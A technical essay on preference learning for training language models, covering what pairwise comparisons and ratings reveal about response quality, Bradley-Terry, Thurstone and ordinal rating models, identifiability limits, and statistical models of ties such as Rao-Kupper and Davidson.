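# Uncertainty about comparisons and uncertainty about absolute quality in preference learning

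## What comparisons and ratings record

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers how good things are from people's judgments of them. AI developers use it to train language models, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of its responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In the later stages of training, developers now also use methods that reward a model for passing automatic checks, for instance in mathematics, but RLHF remains the main tool for style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

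*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), illustrates such judgments with an example from PRISM, a collection of people's verdicts on the output of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking. The annotator, the person who gave the judgment, preferred the second response.

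The annotator's choice indicates which response is better, but not how much better it is or whether either is good enough for someone who needs the answer. If the cautious response had named a politician who never held the office, the annotator might still have preferred it, and the record would look the same. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often not correct. It is better than the alternative on the screen, but both may be right or both wrong.

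Researchers can ask for a graded comparison to find out how much better one response is than another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, offered five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some early RLHF work used an eight-step scale, which has no option for a tie. Grades give some information about preference strength, but the scale doesn't define how large a difference counts as "much better", and developers have often discarded the grades and trained only on which response was preferred. Without grades, the size of the difference is not recorded. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, observe that a ranking cannot show whether a person's first and second choices are nearly equal or drastically different.

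A rating is meant to show whether a response is good enough, because it judges the response against a standard rather than against another response. On the example scale in Lambert's book, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. The response "Jacob Zuma" would get a 1 regardless of which response it was shown with. However, annotators often give two responses the same rating, and they interpret the scale differently. Pearce and Erosheva cite research on job performance and attitudes in which comparative judgments were less noisy than ratings.

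### From comparisons to quality

The usual route from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in a study of chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. It assigns each response a single number, its quality. If A has quality a and B has quality b, the chance that an annotator chooses A over B is

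P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal qualities give a win probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap enters the formula, so the qualities have no natural zero. Each extra unit of quality multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7. So if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.73, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.88. The rule that odds multiply along a chain is enough to derive the whole formula, but people's preferences need not follow it.

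Developers fit a reward model by making the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. If the model scores the chosen response 1 unit higher than the other, the penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 unit lower, the penalty is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

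Louis Thurstone had proposed a rival in 1927. In Thurstone's model each response makes an impression on the annotator, equal to its quality plus random noise from a normal distribution, and the annotator picks the stronger impression. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, then

P(A over B) = Φ(a − b),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Replace the normal noise with Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution that describes the largest of many random values, and the Bradley-Terry formula comes out instead. The units differ, but dividing the gap by 1.7 brings the two models almost into line:

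| Quality gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, gap divided by 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In practice, Hamilton and colleagues report, the two fits are usually very similar.

Where the probability comes from matters more than which of these curves is used. Chess players meet many opponents, and with enough games one can check a probability of 0.73 by counting wins. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that in reward modeling, by contrast, annotators typically compare a given pair of responses only once. The reward model therefore has to compute a response's quality from features of its text, using what it learned from similar responses. If it gives a probability of 0.73 for a pair, there are usually no repeated judgments of that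 pair to check the prediction against.

### From ratings to quality

The simplest model of ratings comes from tests of video and audio quality. In the version of Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*,

rating = quality + annotator's offset + noise.

The offset is positive for a lenient annotator and negative for a severe one. The noise is normally distributed, and its standard deviation can differ between annotators. If all annotators are equally noisy, the best estimates of the qualities and offsets come from least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted ratings. If they are not, each rating from an annotator whose noise has twice the standard deviation of another's gets a quarter of the weight.

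Suppose one annotator gives the Ramaphosa response a 4 and the Zuma response a 2, while another gives them 5 and 3. Qualities of 4.5 and 2.5, with annotator offsets of −0.5 and +0.5, reproduce all four ratings. So do qualities of 3.5 and 1.5 with offsets of +0.5 and +1.5. We therefore cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the responses are good or the annotators are lenient. Li and colleagues fix the absolute level by requiring the offsets to average zero, which assumes that the annotators as a group are neither harsh nor generous. The problem is worse when annotators rate different items. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers two reviewers who each score a different paper, where a gap between the scores may come from the reviewers as easily as from the papers.

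Least squares also treats ratings as amounts, although an annotator with a 1-to-5 scale has only five possible answers. A more careful model supposes that the annotator forms an impression on a continuous scale, again quality plus normal noise, and that four thresholds cut the scale into five ratings. The formula, which *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) takes from psychometrics, is

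P(rating k) = Φ(upper threshold of k − quality) − Φ(lower threshold of k − quality).

If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a response of quality 1 has a 38% chance of getting a 4, a 31% chance of getting a 5 and a 24% chance of getting a 3. An annotator whose thresholds are all one unit higher will most often give the same response a 3, and will give it a 5 only 7% of the time.

Shifting all of a person's thresholds by the same amount has the same effect as an offset. But people may also space their thresholds differently, which an offset can't correct. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which predicts the scores that particular judges will give a text, describes a version with separate thresholds for each judge. It also notes that the ratings don't determine the scale, because doubling a judge's predicted impressions, noise and thresholds together leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

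Averaging ratings can mislead when the steps between them cover unequal amounts of quality. Suppose half the annotators give response A a 5 and half give it a 2, while everyone gives B a 4. B has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. But if the step from 4 to 5 covers as much quality as three ordinary steps, a 5 should count as 7, and A has the higher average, 4.5 to 4. *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* cites Liddell and Kruschke's warning that treating ordered categories as plain numbers can distort the size of a difference and even reverse it.

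One remedy is to collect both comparisons and ratings. Pearce and Erosheva fit a joint model in which each item has a single quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, that generates both its ratings and its rankings. The ratings determine the absolute level of quality, and a separate parameter controls how closely the judges' rankings agree. For two items whose qualities differ by 0.1, the probability that a judge ranks the better one higher is 0.53 when that parameter is 1 and 0.98 when it is 40. A large majority can therefore prefer one item even when the difference in quality is small.

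### Three sources of uncertainty

A comparison probability of 0.73 can mean that 73 out of 100 people consistently prefer A, or that each person would choose A 73 times out of 100. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model under the first reading. In their derivation, each annotator sees the true qualities through a fixed personal bias, and the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn from the population. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the act of judging, as in the second reading. If each person votes only once, the data are consistent with both readings.

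Repeating a comparison tests whether an annotator's preference is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier verdicts. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases, including 73.9% of those they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". An annotator who picks a favorite with probability 0.8 each time would also repeat the choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The samples are small, with only 29 pairs in the "slightly better" group, so the difference between the two grades could be chance. Some of the mismatches may also have been second verdicts of "about the same", which did not count as agreement.

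Disagreement between annotators is easier to measure, and researchers report it more often. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. They agreed more about law and regulation than about the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels, which seems too low. If every expert picks A with probability 0.8, two experts agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a given expert 80% of the time. Disagreement also doesn't prove that experts have different tastes, since two experts with the same tastes will sometimes disagree if both are unsure.

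The remaining source of uncertainty is too little data. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 annotators and the same split, it falls below 1 point. The margin of error on an average rating is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings.

More data removes only the uncertainty about the comparison probability itself. Ten thousand votes can establish that the probability is 0.73, but they do not push it toward 1. Asking one annotator the same question many times shows which answer that person favors, but leaves their next answer as hard to predict as before. Asking more people measures how divided the population is without reducing the disagreement.

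Richer models can describe the variation between people. Liu and colleagues discuss one that multiplies the quality gap by a reliability number for each annotator. A gap of 1 then gives a comparison probability of 0.88 for an annotator with reliability 2 and 0.62 for one with reliability 0.5. This model still assumes a single true ordering that some people track better than others. Liu and colleagues argue that when people want different things, the statistician has to decide whether to estimate average utility (quality in the sense of value to a person), a subgroup's utility, or an individual's.

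### What "actually better" can mean

That decision determines what a comparison is evidence for. "A is actually better than B" may mean that A is better on average for the people it affects. A can be better in this sense and still lose a vote among annotators, because a majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority with a great deal at stake, and because the annotators may not be the people affected.

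It may also mean that A is better by one person's considered judgment, the view that person would hold after adequate time and thought. This is the natural standard in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants judged answers to their own questions, and half of the answers were written with access to the participant's memories. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that drew on memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. This near-even split gives no individual participant a reason to prefer either kind of answer. A single click is also not the same as a considered judgment, since many verdicts changed within three days.

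It may also mean that A is correct by an external test, such as running a program or looking up a fact. Whether such a test exists depends on the prompt. Lambert contrasts two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. A reference work cannot rank the poems, but it can show who was president of South Africa when the PRISM annotator asked. The answer would have been Ramaphosa even if every annotator had chosen Zuma.

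## What comparison probabilities can determine in theory

Suppose one annotator has stable preferences and judges every pair of responses as many times as we like. We then know every comparison probability exactly, so neither disagreement between annotators nor scarce data adds uncertainty. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Even under these ideal conditions, comparisons do not identify how good a response is, and they identify how much better one response is than another only under further assumptions.

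### Absolute level

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference in quality between two responses, so adding the same constant to the quality of every response to a prompt leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged. The same is true of Thurstone's model. A prompt with two excellent responses and a prompt with two useless ones can therefore have identical comparison probabilities, in which case no number of comparisons within each prompt can distinguish them.

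As long as annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant. A reward model may score an answer about medicine at 8 and a poem at 3, but its training comparisons don't show that the answer is better than the poem. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to the same prompt. If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, the free constants for a thousand prompts could be reduced to one. That one would remain until someone judged at least one response against a fixed standard.

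The free constants don't affect which response to a prompt is best, because that depends only on the gaps between responses. But they matter when deciding whether the best response is good enough to use.

Uncertainty can cancel in the same way. Suppose two answers to a medical question recommend the same drug, and answer A explains the dose more clearly than answer B, but the annotator does not know whether the drug is the right one. A's quality is 5 + S + e and B's is 4 + S + f, where S is the part that depends on the drug and e and f are small independent errors. All three are normally distributed, and S has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. S cancels when B's quality is subtracted from A's, so the difference has a mean of 1 and, if e and f each have a standard deviation of 0.35, a standard deviation of about 0.5. The annotator can therefore be almost sure that A is better than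 B, with a probability of Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), or about 0.98, even though the probability that A exceeds a standard of 5, its own mean, is only 0.50.

This happens because both answers involve the same drug. If the quality of each were just as uncertain but for unrelated reasons, the difference in quality would have a standard deviation of about 4.3, and the chance that A is better would fall to 0.59.

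An annotator can also be confident that two answers are good but unsure which is better. Suppose the annotator estimates the qualities of A and B at 6 and 5.5, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, and anything above 4 is acceptable. A is acceptable with probability 0.977 and B with probability 0.933, so both are acceptable with probability 0.91. The difference in quality has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the probability that A is better is only Φ(0.35), or 0.64.

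These figures are degrees of belief, and an annotator's choices may not reveal them. An annotator who always chose the answer with the higher expected quality would choose A every time in both examples.

### The size of a gap

Gaps, unlike levels, do affect comparison probabilities, but only relative to the annotator's noise. Written out in full, the Bradley-Terry formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/s)),

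where s is the scale of the noise. As with ratings, doubling the qualities and the noise together changes nothing. The usual formula sets s to 1, which amounts to measuring quality in units of noise.

Noise can differ between kinds of prompt as well as between annotators. Suppose one arithmetic answer is better than another by 1 unit, and so is one poem, but s is 0.5 for arithmetic and 2 for poems. A model that sets s to 1 for both will estimate gaps of 2 for arithmetic and 0.5 for poems. The better poem's advantage will look a quarter as large as the better arithmetic answer's, only because poems are harder to judge.

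Even with constant noise, the quality gaps inferred from comparison probabilities depend on the curve used to relate them. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes. The first beats the second with probability 0.7, the second beats the third with probability 0.8, and the first beats the third with probability 0.903. The logistic curve fits these probabilities with gaps of 0.847 and 1.386. Another curve, made of straight segments, fits them equally well with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. The second gap is 1.64 times the first on the logistic curve but 1.5 times the first on the other, so the two solutions differ in more than their units.

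That is enough to change a decision. Take a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. On the logistic curve the gamble is slightly worse than the certain outcome, and on the other curve it is slightly better. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, which makes the gamble worse on both curves.)

Even without knowing the curve, one can tell which of two responses is better by checking whether its probability of winning is above one half. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a method for training on preferences when the curve is unknown, relies only on estimating which response is better. With enough responses, one can also learn the curve. If A beats B with the same probability that B beats C, the two quality gaps are equal, so the probability that A beats C is the curve's value at twice that gap. Yamasaki (2026),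 in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between estimating the qualities and estimating a rising curve of any shape. All of this assumes the same curve applies to every pair.

### Easy and hard comparisons

The assumption fails when some pairs are easier to compare than others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two comparisons. In the first, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

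Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains a typo. The typo matters little, but no other difference can offset it. A quality gap of 0.1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.04 gives a probability of Φ(2.5), or 0.99, that the response without the typo is preferred. A gap of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 4 gives the same probability.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models that allow for this. The formula is

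P(A over B) = F((a − b) / d(A, B)),

where F is a rising curve and d is a distance that measures how different the options are. For a given gap, the probability moves toward one half as the options become less alike. Thurstone's model belongs to the family if the annotator's impressions of A and B can be correlated. The distance is then the standard deviation of the difference, which is small for two answers that recommend the same drug.

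Tversky and Russo demonstrated the effect in 1969 on a question with a right answer. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. Participants picked the larger one 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape, but 67% against the one of a different shape. They chose the two equal rectangles equally often when comparing them with each other.

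The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce these figures. It converts 85% into a gap of 1.73 and 67% into a gap of 0.71, although the difference in area is the same. Without a direct comparison of the two equal rectangles, the model would score one of them 1.03 higher than the other and predict that it wins 74% of the time. Including that comparison as often as the other two lowers the prediction to 57%, which is still wrong.

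*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training fits scores so that the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs that appear more often count for more, which is why the answer depends on the mix of pairs. Unlimited data recovers the true probabilities if they follow the model, but otherwise some error remains however much data there is. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not.

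The Bradley-Terry model is likely to have problems with responses that share most of their text. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. They warn that it may not fit if someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. An example from the statistician L. J. Savage, retold by He and Natenzon, has the same structure. A child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child immediately prefers a second bicycle that also has a bell to the first, but still cannot choose between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the child would also have to prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony.

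Three probabilities are enough to reveal such a case. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C with probability 0.86. He and Natenzon prove that in their family of models, the probability that A beats C only has to exceed 0.6, the smaller of the other two. Their model fits more data, but its probabilities are harder to interpret, because 0.6 can come from a small gap or from a large gap between options that are hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in cost, network and coverage, where a person who often picks the worse plan may lose a great deal. Pooled choices from people with different tastes can produce the same pattern, which is one reason to begin with a single annotator.

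### One label per pair

So far the annotator has judged each pair many times. Usually there is only one judgment, and A can win it under any comparison probability above zero. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair still keeps falling as A's score lead grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. With one recorded comparison per prompt and no other constraint on the scores, the best-fitting gap is infinite, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out.

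A few more labels may not make the estimate finite. If the true probability that A is preferred is 0.8, three labels will all favor A 51% of the time, and five will do so 33% of the time. Yamasaki gives the general condition for finite estimates: for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beats one in the other group at least once. A dataset with one labeled pair per prompt fails this condition because the rejected response never wins and no comparison connects one prompt to another.

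Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO is meant to keep the trained model close to a reference model, and a setting called τ controls how strongly it does so. At the optimum, the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/τ). With τ at 1 and a comparison probability of 0.8, the gap is 1.39 and the multiplier is 4. If labelers unanimously prefer A, the gap is infinite, so the trained model should never produce B, whatever the value of τ.

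This is less of a problem in practice for separate reward models, they argue, because developers regularize them, which keeps the scores finite. A single label shows only which item in a pair was preferred, so the size of the score gap comes from the regularization and from what the model learned on similar pairs.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-odds with the comparison probability, which cannot exceed 1. If A and B are the only two candidates and equally common, the multiplier on the reference model's odds of A over B at τ = 1 is 1.35 for a comparison probability of 0.8 and 1.65 for a unanimous one. This limit keeps the trained model near the reference model even when every label agrees, but it does not measure how much better A is. With one label per pair, IPO sets the same target for the logarithm of the multiplier, 1/(2τ), whether the rejected response contained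 a typo or dangerous advice.

### Trade-offs between prompts

The sizes of the gaps in quality between responses matter when a developer must give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, even with just two prompts, no algorithm given only records of which response won can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

Suppose the only available models are M and N. M gives the better answer to a question about drug doses, and N gives the better answer to a question about a contract. A hospital and a law firm agree on both verdicts. The hospital values M's advantage on the first question at 10 and N's advantage on the second at 1, so it prefers M. The law firm values them at 1 and 10, so it prefers N. Their comparisons produce identical data, and collecting more only repeats the same verdicts. A deterministic algorithm given this data therefore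 recommends the same model to both, which is wrong for one of them. An algorithm that chooses at random is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

The free constant for each prompt doesn't affect the comparison between M and N, because adding 100 to the score of every answer about doses raises both models equally. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's preferences between models determine the scores except for a constant on each prompt and a single scale shared by all prompts. Records of wins leave the scale free on each prompt separately, so we can't tell from them how much the dose question matters relative to the contract.

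The argument depends on a real trade-off, because a third model that gave the better answer to both questions would satisfy both the hospital and the law firm. To show that such conflicts occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is consistent with their account, but held-out losses can also rise because a model has overfitted its training data, which would not reflect an unavoidable conflict between prompts.

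The proof also depends on annotators comparing two answers to one prompt. If the hospital asked them whether they would rather have both of M's answers or both of N's, a single comparison would identify the right model. Choices can therefore provide the missing information if they require annotators to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Such comparisons are impractical for models that answer millions of prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay for each improvement.

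They also assume that a developer's preferences are consistent enough that a model's value can be written as a sum over prompts. Dropping this assumption would not help, since the algorithm would then have to succeed for a wider range of preferences.

A more practical objection is that the theorem concerns only guarantees. If most improvements are about equally important, counting wins will usually pick the right model, and the proof does not show how often or how badly it would fail. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify the worst case in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a language model as sending each query to one of a fixed number of strategies, with far more queries than strategies. For any algorithm trained on perfect, unlimited comparisons, there are utilities for which the best possible model outperforms the algorithm's model by a factor that grows at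 least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

A similar example has three queries. Strategy A has utilities of 1, 1 and 0 on them, strategy B has 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. A beats C on two queries, but C has the higher total, 2.3 against 2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its reasoning, is a strategy like C, because it helps across many problems but looks wasteful on any problem that turned out not to need it. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and used the model Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

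The two-prompt proof depends on the annotator always picking the better response. If choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the same noise on both prompts, the better response is chosen almost every time when the gap is 10, but with probability 0.73 when the gap is 1. An algorithm could then use repeated judgments to tell the hospital and the law firm apart. Earlier theoretical work on RLHF obtained positive results by assuming that the frequency of choices reveals preference strength.

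Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise reflects preference strength so reliably, and the typo is a clear case where it does not. They add that one would have to know the curve, and even that may not be enough. Suppose two responses have utilities u and v, and the first wins with probability u/(u + v). Utilities of 20 and 10 give a probability of 0.67, and so do utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, although the improvement in the first pair adds a hundred times as much utility. This is still a Bradley-Terry model, with quality equal to the logarithm of utility. Adding a constant to the qualities for one prompt therefore multiplies all the utilities for that prompt by the same factor. This shift was harmless before, but now it changes how much the prompt matters. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under this model, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

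Noise in comparisons therefore reveals the size of quality gaps only if the curve relating gaps to choice probabilities is known, the noise is the same for every prompt, and quality is measured in the units that the developer wants to add up. Large gaps, where the stakes are highest, also take a great many judgments to measure. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the worse response about once in 150 judgments at a gap of 5, once in 22,000 at a gap of 10, and once in 485 million at a gap of 20. No realistic dataset could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

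Zhao and colleagues suggest adding some direct judgments of size, such as by having annotators flag especially poor responses or state how strong a preference is. They cite a result from voting theory in which such judgments keep the worst-case factor below a constant, however many strategies there are. The number of judgments used grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

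## Models that allow ties and rejection of both responses

Some voting systems collect judgments of absolute quality as well as comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, a voter can pick either answer, declare a tie, or report that both are bad. A both-bad vote shows that neither answer met the voter's standard, but a tie is harder to interpret.

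### What a tie can mean

An annotator may report a tie because they missed a difference they would have noticed on a closer reading. The responses may also be clearly different but equally good, or good in such different ways that the annotator cannot rank them, like a moving poem and a funny one. Other ties appear only when annotators' choices are combined. If 50 of 100 annotators choose A and 50 choose B, the Bradley-Terry model estimates a quality gap of zero, even if every annotator had a strong preference.

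More careful annotators could break a tie caused by an overlooked difference, and separate models for separate groups could break one caused by opposing tastes. Neither would break a tie between two responses of equal value.

In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a preference structure he called a semiorder, in which a person prefers A to B only if A's quality exceeds B's by more than some threshold. Someone who likes sweet coffee may not taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, and still prefer 9 grams to 7. The absence of preference is therefore not transitive, although preference is. A model that treated each tie as an equality would imply that 7 and 9 grams taste the same.

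In a semiorder, a tie shows only that the gap in value between two options is smaller than the threshold. Comparing both with a third option can show which one the person values more. Since 9 grams beats 7 and 8 grams does not, this person must value 9 grams above 8, even though the two tie when compared directly.

Philosophers use a similar pattern to argue that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Savage's example of the bicycle and the pony is an early version of the same argument.

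The argument can be used to test whether two tied responses, A and B, are equal. A researcher makes a small improvement to A, such as fixing a clumsy sentence. If the annotator prefers the new version of A to the old one but still cannot choose between the new version and B, then A and B were not equal.

This doesn't yet show that A and B cannot be ranked, because the coffee drinker would give the same answers about 7, 9 and 8 grams. A second improvement to A helps separate the two explanations. If the annotator notices each improvement, the final version of A exceeds the original by more than two thresholds, so B cannot be within one threshold of both. If B still ties with all three versions, a fixed threshold of perception cannot explain the ties. The threshold might, however, be larger for responses that are less alike, just as the noise is larger for less similar options in He and Natenzon's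 models.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain the cases that remain. One view is that the options can be ranked but we don't know enough to do it. Another is that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which option is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) holds that examples like Raz's don't show whether the options are truly incomparable or "better" is vague. Gustafsson (2013) claims that the argument based on such examples fails for a related reason, since some of its comparisons may be indeterminate.

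Ruth Chang proposes that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, runs from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and one small step should not make comparable people incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. This argument calls for caution because it resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else. On all of these views, an annotator's inability to choose between two responses is not evidence that they are equally good.

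### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

The two standard models of ties each add one parameter to the Bradley-Terry model. Both are easiest to write in terms of strengths, u = exp(a) and v = exp(b), where a and b are the qualities of A and B. The Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is then u/(u + v).

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 is in effect a semiorder with noise. As Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, explains, the judge perceives the difference between two items with random error, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. If the threshold is t and θ = exp(t), then

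P(A wins) = u / (u + θv)

P(B wins) = v / (v + θu)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)uv / ((u + θv)(v + θu)).

The winning formula is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by t. When θ is 1 the threshold is zero and ties disappear.

Davidson began from a different requirement in 1970. Luce had proposed, as an axiom of choice, that the odds of choosing A rather than B should depend only on their strengths. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the Rao-Kupper model violates this. Davidson kept the odds at u to v and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The three outcomes are then in the ratio

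A wins : B wins : tie = u : v : δ√(uv).

The parameter δ sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that two items of equal strength tie with probability δ/(2 + δ).

| Strengths of A and B | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 : 1 | Davidson, δ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
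| 4 : 1 | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 : 1 | Davidson, δ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 100 : 1 | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 100 : 1 | Davidson, δ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

When A is four times as strong as B, A wins six times as often as B in the Rao-Kupper model and four times as often in Davidson's. The models differ most for lopsided pairs, where Davidson's still predicts a fair number of ties, so votes on such pairs are the best evidence for choosing between the models. The choice may matter little for ranking chatbots. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that more flexible models of ties predicted votes better, but that the ranking depended more on how the model treated correlations between chatbots' performances.

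Ties can help with unequal noise. In the earlier example, the better arithmetic answer and the better poem each led by 1 unit, but the noise was 0.5 for arithmetic and 2 for poems, which distorted the estimated gaps. Suppose annotators call a tie whenever they perceive a difference of less than 1 unit. The better arithmetic answer then wins 50% of the time, ties 48% and loses 2%. The better poem wins 50%, ties 23% and loses 27%. Fitting a Rao-Kupper model separately to each kind of prompt gives a gap equal to the tie threshold in both cases, so the two estimated gaps are the same size.

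That works only if the smallest difference annotators report reflects the same difference in quality for poems as for arithmetic. The previous section's example of an obvious but trivial typo is a reason to doubt this.

### Discarding ties or splitting them

Analysts who want to keep the plain Bradley-Terry model have two simple options. They can discard ties, or count each one as half a win for both sides. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates AI models from people's votes, does the latter for ties and both-bad votes alike. Suppose the strengths are 4 to 1, so that the true quality gap is 1.39. With unlimited votes, the two shortcuts give these estimates:

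| Votes follow | Ties discarded | Ties counted as half-wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 1.39 | 0.92 |

Discarding ties gives the correct gap in strength between two items if Davidson's model holds, but exaggerates it if Rao and Kupper's does. Counting a tie as half a win for each item shrinks the gap under both models, and is better suited to ranking. Yan notes that when every item meets every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie.

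The difference can be large when most comparisons are ties. Suppose A wins two comparisons, B wins one and 97 are ties. Discarding the ties leaves A ahead by two votes to one, an estimated gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives 50.5 to 49.5, a gap of 0.02. The Rao-Kupper model gives a gap of 0.35 when both of its parameters are fitted to these votes. Three decisive votes are also far too few to show which response is better.

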